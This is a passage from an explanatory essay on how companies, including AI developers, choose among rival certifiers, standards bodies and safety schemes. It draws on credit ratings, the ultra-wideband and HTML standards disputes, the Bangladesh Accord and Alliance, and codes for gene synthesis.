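Suppose the company with the stronger case finds a certifier that endorses everything, and users mistake it for the certifier in the first table. The company is sure of an endorsement, so its expected profit rises from 0.68 to 0.79, but users lose 0.14 on average. Every company would do the same until users noticed and stopped believing endorsements. The company would then have to win them over with a concession of 0.60, leaving it with 0.64, less than the original 0.68. Companies as a group therefore benefit if outsiders can tell strict conveners from lenient ones, even though each company would like to pass off a lenient one as strict.

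Food manufacturers that want to meet the British Retail Consortium's safety standard, for example, choose which of several certification bodies will audit them. *Choosing Certifiers* (Bar and Zheng, 2019) found that manufacturers were more likely to pick bodies that had recently given a larger share of high grades. The paper treats a larger share as a sign of leniency, though it might instead mean that a body had good clients. But *Certifier competition and audit grades* (Zheng and Bar, 2023) also found that grades were higher where certifiers faced more competition. One likely reason the model fails here is that every auditor certifies companies to the same standard, so buyers may look at the grade without asking who gave it. AI developers that promise to hire "an external auditor" of their choice could similarly pick a lenient one.

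Sometimes the audience has to accept an endorsement whatever it thinks of the certifier. US life insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds, and regulators judge the risk by the bonds' credit ratings. Some of these are private ratings, which the rating agency shows only to the investor who pays for them. *Market Knows Best* (2026), by Drexler and Polacek of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that after regulators proposed more detailed capital charges in 2017, the insurers that stood to lose most increased their use of private ratings more than the others did. Over the period, life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold, reaching $478 billion in 2025.

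Drexler and Polacek estimated that private ratings were too generous by about one notch on the rating scale, and by three notches for bonds rated as relatively safe, even after adjusting for privately rated bonds being harder to sell. Regulators gained the power to contest such ratings only in January 2026. A law that accepted any auditor's certificate for an AI model would give developers the same reason to shop for a lenient auditor.

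### Competition among credit rating agencies

Public credit ratings are a harder test, because investors can see them and professionals compare them for a living. Companies that issue bonds pay for these ratings, and for decades they mostly bought them from Standard & Poor's and Moody's. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, though it grew faster in some industries than in others.

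Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's market share to measure how competition affected the two older agencies' ratings. Companies rated as risky ("junk") were 7.7 times as likely as those with safer ratings to default within three years where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share, so the ratings were much less useful for predicting default. The older agencies' ratings also rose and became less informative about what bonds were worth.

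Becker and Milbourn found that bonds rated by Fitch tended to have lower ratings from the two older agencies, the opposite of what we would expect if Fitch had simply attracted companies that were easy to rate highly. Companies also couldn't easily avoid the older agencies, which rated nearly every corporate bond that Fitch did. Their suggested explanation is that an agency has less reason to protect its reputation when it expects less future business. If so, adding a certifier can lower quality even when no company avoids the strict ones.

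But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. If this is right, competition didn't inflate ratings, and something else must explain why ratings predicted defaults less well in some industries. The evidence that competition harms public ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence against private ones.

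### When the people at risk don't decide

For AI safety, a more serious problem with the model is that the people who might be harmed may not be the ones who decide. If an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have been its customers. Suppose an endorsed product does 1 point of damage to bystanders. In the first example, the company makes 0.79 when endorsed and users break even, so the world loses 0.21. Nobody who has a say would object, and even a certifier with an α of 0 would ignore the damage.

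A company will also tailor its concessions to the audience it is trying to convince. A developer courting hospitals might promise accuracy and privacy, while one courting legislators might promise whatever would keep a bill from passing. The agreement will include precautions against harm to people outside that audience only if the audience cares about them.

Lerner and Tirole concluded that a regulator can't improve on a company's choice of certifier when a standard is only mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes things worse when the standard is more attractive. Their analysis covers only a standard's sponsor and users, so it isn't a reason to oppose regulating AI products that endanger other people.

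*Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly, 2016) argues that some judges want to hear more cases, for reasons that include prestige, benefits to the local area and re-election. When plaintiffs have a wide choice of court, these judges have an incentive to favour them over defendants, who can't choose the court. A convener who wants many companies to attend an event has a similar incentive to please them, because they can decline to come. The public, like defendants, has no say in who is chosen.

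### Hidden refusals and multiple signatures

In the basic model, a company applies to one certifier, once. In practice, a company that fails with a strict certifier can try an easier one. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) examines why certifiers often keep the names of failed applicants secret. One reason is that applicants want to avoid the stigma of rejection. Another is that secrecy helps a demanding certifier by casting suspicion on everyone with only a lesser endorsement.

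Suppose a strict certifier endorses products with a *b* above 0, and an easy one endorses those above −0.7. If companies apply only to the easy certifier, endorsed products have an average *b* of 0.15. But if every company tries the strict certifier first, products with only the easy endorsement average −0.35. Users who understood this would demand another 0.5 in concessions from the companies behind those products, while users who had never heard of the strict certifier would demand nothing extra.

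AI developers can also sign several agreements at once. If the agreements are compatible, a company that signs a strict one and a lenient one is still bound by the strict one, so the second signature does no harm in itself. The effect of signing both depends on how outsiders combine the two signatures. Becker and Milbourn describe a bond index that had used the lower of two ratings, so a bond needed both agencies' approval to count as relatively safe. In July 2005, the index added Fitch's ratings and switched to the middle of the three. A bond that one of the older agencies had rated as junk could then qualify with Fitch's approval.

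Outsiders who judge an AI developer by the strictest agreement it has refused to sign are using something like the old rule. If any signature satisfies them, which is a laxer standard than even the new rule, the developer only needs to sign the least demanding agreement on offer.

Most conveners also differ from the model's certifier because they never learn *b*. A king or president who announces companies' promises usually hasn't tested their AI systems. Outsiders then learn what the companies have conceded, but nothing about hidden quality. In the first example, users who understood this would insist on a concession of 0.60 instead of 0.459. An uninformed convener should therefore have to get more from the companies than an informed one, but only if the audience notices the difference.

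### Forum shopping among international institutions

Governments also choose among forums, and not always to get the most favourable ruling. A country with a trade complaint can often take it to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or to a regional body such as the one under the North American Free Trade Agreement. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that the choice depends largely on the precedent a ruling would set. A country that expects to bring similar complaints against many others wants a ruling that applies to all its trade. If other countries could use the ruling against it, it may prefer a regional precedent or none at all. The argument helps explain the two disputes Busch examines, over Mexican brooms and Canadian magazines, but they are limited evidence of how common such calculations are.

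Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, puts more weight on the difficulty of the issue. WTO rules restrict the use of coercive tactics outside the organisation, so the hardest disputes end up at the WTO, while countries settle easier ones elsewhere. This selection bias can make the WTO look ineffective, as it can with peace mediators. A convener who takes on the subject AI developers disagree about most could look ineffective for the same reason.

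By Busch's argument, an AI developer might choose a convener based on how widely the developer's promises would spread. A promise made to one government might apply only in that country, while one made at an international summit could become the starting point for laws in many. A developer might therefore accept a stricter agreement from a convener with narrower reach.

International lending provides some evidence on whether having an alternative lowers standards. The World Bank attaches policy conditions to its loans, and a government that can borrow from China has less need to accept them. Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that the Bank set 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. Other researchers have found that Chinese aid doesn't affect how stringent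 the conditions are. Both findings could be right, since a lender can drop minor conditions and keep the important ones. Similarly, an AI safety agreement with fewer commitments isn't necessarily weaker.

Lenders can limit forum shopping by working together. Clark (*Can International Organizations Constrain States?*) found that lenders cooperate most easily when their most powerful members are close geopolitically. The International Monetary Fund has often worked with European institutions, but less often with a Russian-led fund. Conveners of AI developers could similarly agree on minimum terms, but this would be easier for the US and the UK than for the US and China.

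## What happened when standards bodies split

Technology companies have been choosing between rival conveners for decades, because most of their products have to work with other companies' products. A *compatibility standard* is a set of design rules that makes this possible. The companies usually agree that they need one, but each would like it to be its own design. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) describe this as a *battle of the sexes*, a game in which both sides want to coordinate but disagree about how. Here is an example with invented numbers, with A's payoff first:

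| | B uses A's design | B uses its own design |
|---|---|---|
| A uses its own design | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A uses B's design | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

The companies can settle the matter in a committee, where each holds out until one gives way, or compete in the market, where each can permanently commit to its own design and hope the other follows. If both commit at once, they are stuck with incompatible products.

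### Committees, races and mixtures of the two

According to Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, a committee is slower than a market race but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed. Suppose each extra round of waiting costs the two companies 10% of what they stand to gain, and each company is equally unsure when the other will move. If both give way in the same round of the committee, they toss a coin. The results are:

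| | Committee | Market race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a common standard | 100% | 71% |
| Average wait | 2.2 rounds | 1.4 rounds |
| Expected value to each company | 3.13 | 2.67 |

Farrell and Saloner also studied a mixture, in which the companies keep talking but either can commit to its own design at any time. This mixture does better than the committee alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, takes a similar approach. Its motto is "rough consensus and running code", and its members start building before a committee has settled every detail.

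A neutral outsider could also end the stalemate. If the outsider tossed a coin at the start, each company in the example would expect 3.5, more than from the committee or the race. But a coin may pick the worse design, whereas in a committee the company with the better design tends to hold out longer. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) found that letting a neutral party break deadlocks can improve on both random choice and endless holding out, even if that party knows nothing about the designs. A convener of AI developers might therefore be a useful tie-breaker even without technical expertise, as long as the companies accept its decision.

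### How commercial stakes slow a committee

Holding out becomes more attractive as the prize for winning grows. If the winner in the example got 6 instead of 4, the committee's average wait would rise from 2.2 rounds to 5.3. Each company would expect to get 3.15, hardly more than before, because the companies would lose almost all of the extra value to delay.

The IETF changed in this way as the internet became commercial. Its early members were mostly academic and government researchers, but the share of participants from private organisations rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) examined 2,601 proposals that members submitted between 1993 and 2003. For each working group, Simcoe measured the share of organisations on the mailing list that were commercial, called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

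Commercial groups might have worked on harder problems. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with documents that go through the same review, often in the same group, but don't get the IETF's endorsement, so nobody has much reason to block them. Relative to these documents, each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Commercial participation grew by 30 points during the 1990s, so a typical standard took about eight months longer. The average standard in the sample took 774 days. The main comparison leaves out the roughly 40% of proposals that the IETF never published, so it misses any dispute that ended without a standard.

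In Simcoe's model, the delay is excessive only if the companies disagree about the design and find it costly to compensate the loser. IETF proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others, and Simcoe attributes this to those authors being less able or willing to make concessions. A convener may therefore save time by finding something to offer the losing side. For AI developers, a common incident-reporting form should be quicker to agree on than a minimum testing period, which would cost some of them much more than others.

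IETF members who disliked a decision had few other standards bodies to turn to. A board also had to approve each new working group, partly to stop members from seeking a more sympathetic group. The companies developing ultra-wideband radio had more standards bodies to choose from.

### Ultra-wideband radio

In December 2002 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose committees write the Wi-Fi standards, approved a project on ultra-wideband radio. The technology was meant to send data over a few metres at up to 480 megabits per second, for example from a camera to a television. The project's task group, 802.15.3a, soon had two rival designs. Intel and Texas Instruments backed a multiband design, which split the signal among 14 frequency bands. Motorola and its former chip division, Freescale, backed a direct-sequence design, which spread the signal across a much wider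 band.

Members first voted to choose between the designs, and the winner then needed 75% in a second vote. According to Miller (2003), in *Albuquerque Meeting Minutes*, the multiband design won the first vote in November 2003 by 89 to 65 but fell short in the second. Many opponents argued that it would interfere with other radio equipment or break US rules, and some wanted a firmer promise of free patent licences. By January 2005 the direct-sequence design was ahead, as Wineinger (2005), in *Monterey Meeting Minutes*, recorded, but it had the same problem:

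| Confirmation vote | Yes | No | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiband, November 2003 | 96 | 69 | 58% |
| Direct-sequence, January 2005 | 82 | 70 | 54% |
| Direct-sequence, later the same day | 65 | 52 | 56% |

The direct-sequence camp proposed a standard with both designs as options, or a simple shared mode that would let the two kinds of device coordinate. The multiband camp had turned down such offers before, saying that customers wanted a single design. One of its leaders, Anuj Batra, replied that the direct-sequence side had refused a compromise too. Hoping to force an agreement, some members suggested setting a deadline after which the group would disband.

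The multiband camp had organised itself as the WiMedia Alliance, and in early 2005 its members submitted the design to Ecma International, a smaller standards body to which they also belonged. Ecma's general assembly had 18 voting companies that December, including Intel and Microsoft. RF Globalnet's *Ecma Releases UWB Standard Based On WiMedia UWB Radio Platform* (2005) reported the new standard the same month. Ecma then sent it to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) through a fast-track procedure, and it became an international standard.

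On 19 January 2006 the IEEE group voted to disband, with 94.7% in favour, according to Microwave Journal. In his email *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*, the group's chairman, Heile (2006), explained that one alliance would accept a joint proposal, but the other refused and had enough votes to block progress. He said the members had decided to "duke it out in the market place". In another email, *Proposed action on 802.15.3a PAR withdrawal*, he complained that such clashes were becoming more common and that the 75% rule made blocking easy.

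The rule explains the deadlock better than the move to Ecma does, because the group was already stuck in 2003, more than a year before that move. But once the multiband camp had another route to an official standard, it had less reason to give way at the IEEE.

A large customer then settled the matter in about ten weeks. In late March, the group that manages Bluetooth chose the multiband design for its next generation of products. In April, according to Engadget's *Freescale and Motorola ditch the UWB Forum* (2006), Freescale and Motorola left the UWB Forum, the alliance they had founded to promote the direct-sequence design. Techdirt's *Freescale's Decision To Pursue Own UWB Spec Not Looking So Wise* (2006) reported that two of Freescale's first customers had switched to the multiband design by July.

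The multiband companies gained little from winning. In March 2009 the alliance announced that it would hand its specifications to the Bluetooth and USB groups and close. Two start-ups and Intel's ultra-wideband research group had already shut down. The Bluetooth group was turning to Wi-Fi for fast transfers instead. Eric Broockman, who ran one of the remaining chip companies, told InternetNews that the USB side had wanted speed and the Bluetooth side low power consumption, and that the alliance was "getting torn apart all the time".

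Microwave Journal warned in 2006 that without a standard, ultra-wideband might lose the market to other technologies. That may have happened, but ultra-wideband also faced regulatory obstacles and a recession, so it might have struggled even if the IEEE had agreed on a design in 2003.

### Two standards for office documents

The dispute over office documents ended with two official standards. Members of OASIS, an industry consortium, developed the OpenDocument format for text files and spreadsheets. ISO's members approved it in 2006 with no votes against. Microsoft, which sold most of the world's office software, had its own format, Office Open XML. Farrell and Simcoe say Microsoft submitted this format to ISO in response to requests from the European Union. The format first went to Ecma, which approved it and put it on ISO's fast track.

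The voters at ISO were national standards bodies, and the format had to pass two tests. At least two thirds of the votes from countries participating in the relevant technical committee had to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all national votes could be against. It failed both in September 2007, according to Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) and Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500*, and passed both in March 2008, according to ISO (2008):

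| | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating countries in favour | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| All national votes against | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

The first ballot produced about 3,500 comments. National delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 and changed the text. Each country then had 30 days to reconsider its vote. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval, but the appeals failed that August. The European Commission asked several national bodies, including Norway's, about alleged irregularities in how they had reached their positions, according to EDRi's *OOXML adopted as a new standard by ISO*. Better drafting and heavy lobbying could both have changed votes between the ballots, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

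ISO could approve Microsoft's format without withdrawing its approval of OpenDocument. Google (2007), which supported OpenDocument, had objected that a good standard already existed, but nobody had to give up a design for the second one to pass. Users could also tolerate two standards because most word processors can convert files from rival formats, if not always perfectly, whereas a radio can't easily convert a signal it wasn't built to receive.

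Critics of the fast track say it weakens the due process and balance of interests that are supposed to set formal bodies apart from consortia. Users may then trust a company's technology more than they should because it carries the formal body's name. The same could happen in AI safety if a few developers wrote a standard in their own organisation and took it to a formal body for quick approval. Outsiders might not realise how little of the text the formal body had written.

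### HTML and the browser makers

The history of HTML, the language of web pages, shows that a convener's formal position may count for little if the companies that must carry out its decisions leave. Farrell and Simcoe report that Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, gave delays at another standards body, the IETF, as a main reason for creating the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

In 2004, the W3C wanted to replace HTML with XHTML 2, a stricter language that wasn't compatible with existing web pages. At a workshop that June, the browser makers Mozilla and Opera asked it to extend HTML instead, but they lost a straw poll. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to do the work themselves.

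The W3C reversed course in 2007, when it started a new HTML group that adopted the WHATWG's text as its starting point. In 2009 it announced the end of work on XHTML 2. But the two organisations disagreed about whether a standard should ever be finished. The W3C wanted numbered editions that companies could refer to in contracts, while the WHATWG preferred a single text that it could correct at any time. They split again in 2012, and the W3C published its HTML5 standard in 2014. For several years HTML had two official descriptions, with small differences that web developers and browser engineers had to track.

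On 28 May 2019 the W3C and the WHATWG signed an agreement that left the WHATWG in charge of the text. The W3C stopped publishing a competing version and agreed to review and endorse snapshots of the WHATWG's version.

The voting rule mattered much less here than in the IEEE, because a majority at the W3C couldn't make a browser maker implement a standard. Web developers had no use for features that browsers didn't support, so they followed the browsers. They also wanted each page to work in every browser, which put pressure on the two organisations to agree on one text, though this took fifteen years. The browser makers' power came from their products rather than from any rule, and the leading AI developers would have similar power over a standards body that relied on them to adopt its standards. A government could weaken that power by requiring compliance by law.

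### When consortia help formal bodies

Some consortia help a formal body instead of replacing it. The IEEE group working on 802.11n, a faster version of Wi-Fi, had also been stuck. Poe (2006) reports in *A Mixed Week for Wireless Standards* that Intel, Cisco, Atheros and other companies formed the Enhanced Wireless Consortium in October 2005 and wrote a proposal to break the stalemate. The IEEE group unanimously approved a compromise draft based on the consortium's approach in Hawaii, the same week the ultra-wideband group gave up there.

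The consortium let rivals bargain in a smaller group, then brought the result back to a body where everyone else could vote on it. Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006) reported that many people outside the consortium complained that it had held up the draft for two months with little apparent reason. Intel was a leading member of both the successful consortium and the WiMedia Alliance, so its general attitude to compromise can't explain the different outcomes.

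A study cited by Farrell and Simcoe attributed 44% of about 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop to consortia, 36% to formal bodies and 20% to individual companies. Small consortia often draft a standard and then submit it to a formal body for certification. They may also be faster, because their members can agree on looser procedures and leave out determined opponents. But Simcoe found that consortia also have long delays when their members disagree about commercially important technology.

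Putting opponents in separate forums works well if users want variety and can easily convert between designs. Otherwise, it may only help each side prepare for a fight. Supporters of Blu-ray and HD-DVD, two incompatible video discs, set up separate forums, which promoted their own discs until one format lost.

Separate bodies can also divide the work. Simcoe (2013) found that the internet's modular design let the IETF and the W3C specialise in different standards. A page written in HTML doesn't depend on how the network delivers it, so one body can change its standards without asking the other. Separate AI agreements on testing and incident reporting would need the same independence.

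### Why caution is harder to standardise

Companies usually follow a compatibility standard once their rivals do, even if they voted against it. In the first table, if A uses its own design, B gets 3 by adopting that design and only 1 by using a different one. Such standards are self-enforcing. Simcoe notes that standards bodies can therefore do without the monitoring and penalties that people need when they share a limited resource, such as a fishery. The IEEE couldn't have forced Freescale to change its chips, but it didn't need to once Freescale's customers had left.

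In a prisoner's dilemma over a costly safety precaution, companies lack the incentive that compatibility gives them to follow a technical standard, because breaking the agreement doesn't stop a company's products from working with anyone else's. The market pushed rival versions of HTML towards a single standard, but it wouldn't necessarily do the same for two rival safety texts, because a developer that follows the weaker one may lose no customers. The histories of standards bodies are therefore better evidence about how rivals reach an agreement than about whether they would keep a promise to be careful.

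The comparison is closer if AI developers are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to take care once it is sure the others will. It is also closer for the parts of a safety agreement that resemble a technical standard. If insurers, auditors and hospitals learn to read one format for test results, a developer that uses another will have to explain its results to each of them. This gives it a commercial reason to adopt the common format, but not to run more tests or to hold back a model that does badly in them.

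## Rival safety schemes for the same industry

Two rival safety schemes can coexist for years. Customers and campaigners can compare them, and a company in the more lenient scheme may have to explain why it didn't join the stricter one. That pressure could raise standards, but standards could also fall if companies join the lenient scheme to avoid the strict one. Clothing brands, makers of synthetic genes and forestry companies have each had a choice between two schemes, and these cases give some evidence on which effect is stronger.

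### Two agreements on garment factories in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013, the eight-storey Rana Plaza building collapsed near Dhaka, killing more than 1,100 workers. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) reports that auditors had checked two of its factories in the usual way shortly before the collapse. The factories made clothes for foreign brands, and within three months two groups of brands had started separate five-year safety programmes.

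Unions convened the first scheme, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. In 2012, Bangladeshi unions and campaign groups had drafted a similar agreement that would take effect only if at least four companies signed. Only two did, the American company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo, according to *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives* (Ahlquist and Mosley, 2021). After the collapse, two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, pressed brands to sign a new version. Forty brands and retailers signed at first, and the total had risen to 220 companies by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* page. Much the same organisations had offered a similar text the year before, so the disaster probably explains most of the increase.

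Three brands and three unions sat on the Accord's steering committee. According to Partners for Dignity and Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020), the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, appointed a neutral chair, so neither side had a majority.

Gap, Sears and other American retailers refused to sign the Accord because they thought it would increase their legal liability. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, brought North American companies together in New York on 29 May, with the former senators George Mitchell and Olympia Snowe as chairs (PR Newswire's *Leading North American Retailers and Brands to Address Systemic Safety Issues* (2013)). In July they launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Mitchell and Snowe presented themselves as neutral brokers, but The Nation's *Think Tank Releasing Rival Bangladesh Safety Accord Receives Funds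 From Walmart* reported that the think tank had taken money from Walmart, one of the Alliance's leading members. A convener funded by a member company can still get companies to agree, but its endorsement will do less to convince outsiders.

Donaghey and Reinecke's comparison shows how far the two agreements differed:

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, from 20 countries | 29, all but one from North America |
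| Role of unions | Three of seven committee seats | An advisory committee |
| Minimum stay | Five years | Two years |
| Fee | Up to $0.5 million | Up to $1 million a year |
| Orders from Bangladesh | Companies keep up their volumes for two years | No promise |
| Disputes | Binding arbitration that home-country courts can enforce | No binding arbitration |
| Factories, October 2016 | 1,646 | 770, about half of them shared with the Accord |

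J-PAL's *The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* describes the Alliance as legally binding, but Donaghey and Reinecke found that only the fees were. The Alliance's largest members paid higher fees than the Accord's, so money can't have been their main objection to the Accord. They stayed out of the Accord because it let unions take them to arbitration.

The unions used that power in 2016, when the two federations brought claims against two brands they accused of failing to deal with hazards that inspectors had found. Ahlquist and Mosley report that both brands settled, and that one agreed to pay $2 million for repairs and $300,000 to a union fund for workers.

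### What each scheme took from the other

Donaghey and Reinecke conducted 69 interviews with unions, brands, factory owners and others between 2013 and 2015. They concluded that competition between the schemes had a "levelling up" effect. The Accord came first and set demanding terms, and the Alliance had to match some of them to be taken seriously. The Alliance adopted specialised inspections of structures, wiring and fire safety, published its inspectors' reports, and created the advisory labour committee. Nine months after the launch, it added a clause against punishing workers who refused unsafe work, as the committee had requested.

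The Alliance's commitments were often weaker than the Accord's. Its worker-protection clause covered only workers who faced "an imminent and serious danger", while the Accord protected anyone who believed a building was unsafe. A factory that retaliated against a worker lost all its Accord customers, but each Alliance brand could decide whether to keep buying from the factory.

The two schemes adopted a common building standard, based on Bangladesh's building code, because many factories made clothes for brands in both and their owners couldn't sensibly follow two different lists of structural repairs. The ILO helped negotiate the standard and a common template for reports. The schemes also accepted each other's inspections of shared factories. A factory owner therefore had nothing to gain from asking for the more lenient scheme's inspectors, at least for the first inspection.

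The Accord learned from its rival too. Local factory owners complained that it excluded them, whereas the Alliance had given the head of their trade association a seat on its board. The Accord responded by meeting formally with the association twice a year, but didn't offer it a seat.

The Alliance also did better at paying workers when inspectors closed a dangerous factory. It paid up to two months' wages from its own fund, often starting within days. The Accord entitled workers to four or six months' pay, but it expected them to negotiate this with their employer, and nobody had made sure that the money was available. When Donaghey and Reinecke wrote, workers at only one of eight closed factories had received the full amount. Some officials of unions that had signed the Accord told the two researchers that they preferred the Alliance's system.

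The interviews can't establish whether the Alliance drew companies away from the Accord. If most of its members would otherwise have joined neither scheme, the Alliance brought inspections to factories that would have had none, but if many would have signed the Accord under pressure, the Alliance gave them a way to avoid arbitration.

Ahlquist and Mosley used US customs records to identify companies that imported clothes from Bangladesh and examined which of them joined a scheme. American companies were much less likely to join either one, especially the Accord. This suggests that many of the Alliance's members would have stayed out of the Accord even if the Alliance had not existed, although 22 American companies did sign the Accord. Companies were more likely to join if they had well-known brands, were listed on a stock exchange or imported a lot from Bangladesh. Only a minority of American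 garment imports from the country could be traced to members of either scheme. Comparisons between the two schemes put pressure on Walmart and Gap but had little effect on importers that shoppers didn't know.

Both schemes also dealt only with their members' direct suppliers. In March 2017 they covered 2,256 factories, fewer than a third of those making clothes for export, according to NYU Stern's *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017). Thousands of smaller factories worked as subcontractors with little oversight.

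### Same factories, different grades

The Accord and the Alliance shared a common standard but rated factories' progress differently. In early 2017, each scheme reported that about 75% of the safety problems it had found were fixed. Yet NYU Stern found from the schemes' own publications that the Accord listed 94% of its factories as behind schedule, while the Alliance listed 35%.

Four campaign groups took advantage of the shared factories to investigate the difference. In International Labor Rights Forum, Worker Rights Consortium, Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network's *Dangerous Delays on Worker Safety* (2016), they identified 175 factories that supplied five large Alliance members and also appeared in the Accord's records. The Accord published the status of every repair at each factory, while the Alliance published only an overall grade. According to the Accord's records,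 62% of the factories lacked viable fire exits, 62% had no properly working fire alarm system and 47% had major structural problems. The two schemes graded the same 175 factories very differently:

- The Accord classed 89% as behind schedule.
- The Alliance classed 67% as either on track or finished.

When the groups asked the Alliance about this, its country director, James Moriarty, explained that "on track" meant the Alliance was confident a factory would be substantially safe by the time the programme ended in 2018. A factory could therefore miss its original deadline by more than a year and still be rated "on track".

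Moriarty also argued that the Accord's records were out of date, because Alliance staff were now making the follow-up visits at many of these factories. The groups replied that the Accord asked factory managers for monthly updates, and that managers had no reason to hide repairs they had made. The Alliance said in a further response, published in RMG Times' *Dangerous Delays on Worker Safety report against Alliance rebutted by Alliance*, that it met the Accord's engineers every month and that they had never raised these issues.

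The four groups weren't neutral, since they had witnessed the signing of the Accord and wanted Alliance brands to join it. Some records may well have been out of date. But the Alliance's own definition of "on track" is enough to explain much of the gap, and NYU Stern found a similar gap across all factories. Food manufacturers could likewise look for generous grades when choosing among auditors for a single British standard. Competition can improve the rules while weakening the grading, because outsiders can compare two published rulebooks much more easily than two assessments of a fire exit.

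The comparison was possible only because some factories supplied brands in both schemes and the Accord published details. For factories that supplied only Alliance brands, outsiders had nothing to check the grades against.

### Repairs, and what the studies show about the convener

By the end of their five years, both schemes reported that most of the original repairs were done. Partners for Dignity and Rights gives the Accord's figure as 90% in October 2018, and Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report* gives the Alliance's as 93% that December. The difference doesn't show that the Alliance did better.

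The Accord's 90% includes repairs that factories had reported but inspectors hadn't yet confirmed, and it leaves out hazards that inspectors found on later visits. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) counts 131,953 hazards from initial and later inspections and 97,235 confirmed repairs, or 74%.

The Alliance's 93% covers only the factories still affiliated with it and excludes the 178 it had removed for making too little progress, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2019). If 600 factories of similar size remained, and the 178 had completed half their repairs, including them would lower the figure to about 83%. Removal is a real penalty, and the Alliance used it more often than the Accord did. But NYU Stern points out that brands lose their influence over a factory once they stop buying from it, which may leave its workers in a dangerous building.

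The schemes diverged most clearly after 2018. The Alliance closed in December 2018, and some of its members set up a smaller organisation, Nirapon, to continue monitoring. The Accord's members renewed their agreement in 2018, 2021 and 2023. In June 2020 they handed the Accord's inspections to a Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, in which brands, unions and manufacturers each hold six board seats. As of June 2026 the council covered 1,773 factories and had confirmed 81% of repairs, according to its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The unions remained parties to the agreement throughout, so they, and not just the brands, always had a reason to ask for its renewal.

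Two quantitative studies measured how workers fared, but neither compared the two conveners. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, ran an experiment with the Alliance's help. Many factories had ignored a Bangladeshi law requiring them to set up safety committees of workers and managers. The Alliance began to enforce the law in 41 factories, chosen at random from 84. Those factories complied significantly more, and indicators of their safety improved by a small but statistically significant amount. Wages, employment and productivity didn't suffer. However, only the factories that were already well managed improved, and workers in the badly managed ones became less satisfied with their jobs.

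Because Boudreau chose the factories at random, this is good evidence that a group of buyers can make suppliers safer by enforcing a rule together, even without giving unions a vote. But only the Alliance did the enforcing, so the experiment can't show whether the Accord would have achieved more, or whether the Alliance would have enforced the rule on committees without a rival.

*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) used national labour surveys to estimate how garment workers would have fared without the reforms that followed Rana Plaza. Working conditions improved, and women's wages rose at first but later fell. The study measures the combined effect of the two schemes, a higher minimum wage and brands' new reluctance to use small subcontractors, so it can't separate one convener's influence from another's. It shows that workers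 may bear some of the cost of a safety agreement.

### Two codes for gene synthesis

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order for laboratories. They check their orders and customers to avoid supplying material for a biological weapon. In October 2007, an early industry consortium agreed on a way to report suspicious orders to the FBI, but it depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology. Meanwhile, five German companies had founded the International Association of Synthetic Biology (IASB), which began drafting a code of conduct for these checks.

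In 2009, while the association was still working on its code, two of the largest companies, DNA2.0 of California and Geneart of Germany, proposed a different standard. In a news report that the Lifeboat Foundation republished, Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, who was studying the industry, called the result "a standards war that is a race to the bottom". He feared that a single company with a lower standard could drag down the rest. Careful checks take staff time, so a company that did less checking could charge less, and its rivals might have to do the same. Maurer's university had helped the association with its code, so he wasn't an entirely independent observer.

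Whether a lower standard is profitable depends on how customers respond. Suppose a company earns a 20% profit on sales of 100, and a cheaper screening system would save it 1. If customers who make up 5% of its sales left in response, it would lose 1 in profit, which would cancel the saving. So even a few large customers who care about screening could stop a race to lower standards, unless the lower price attracted enough new customers.

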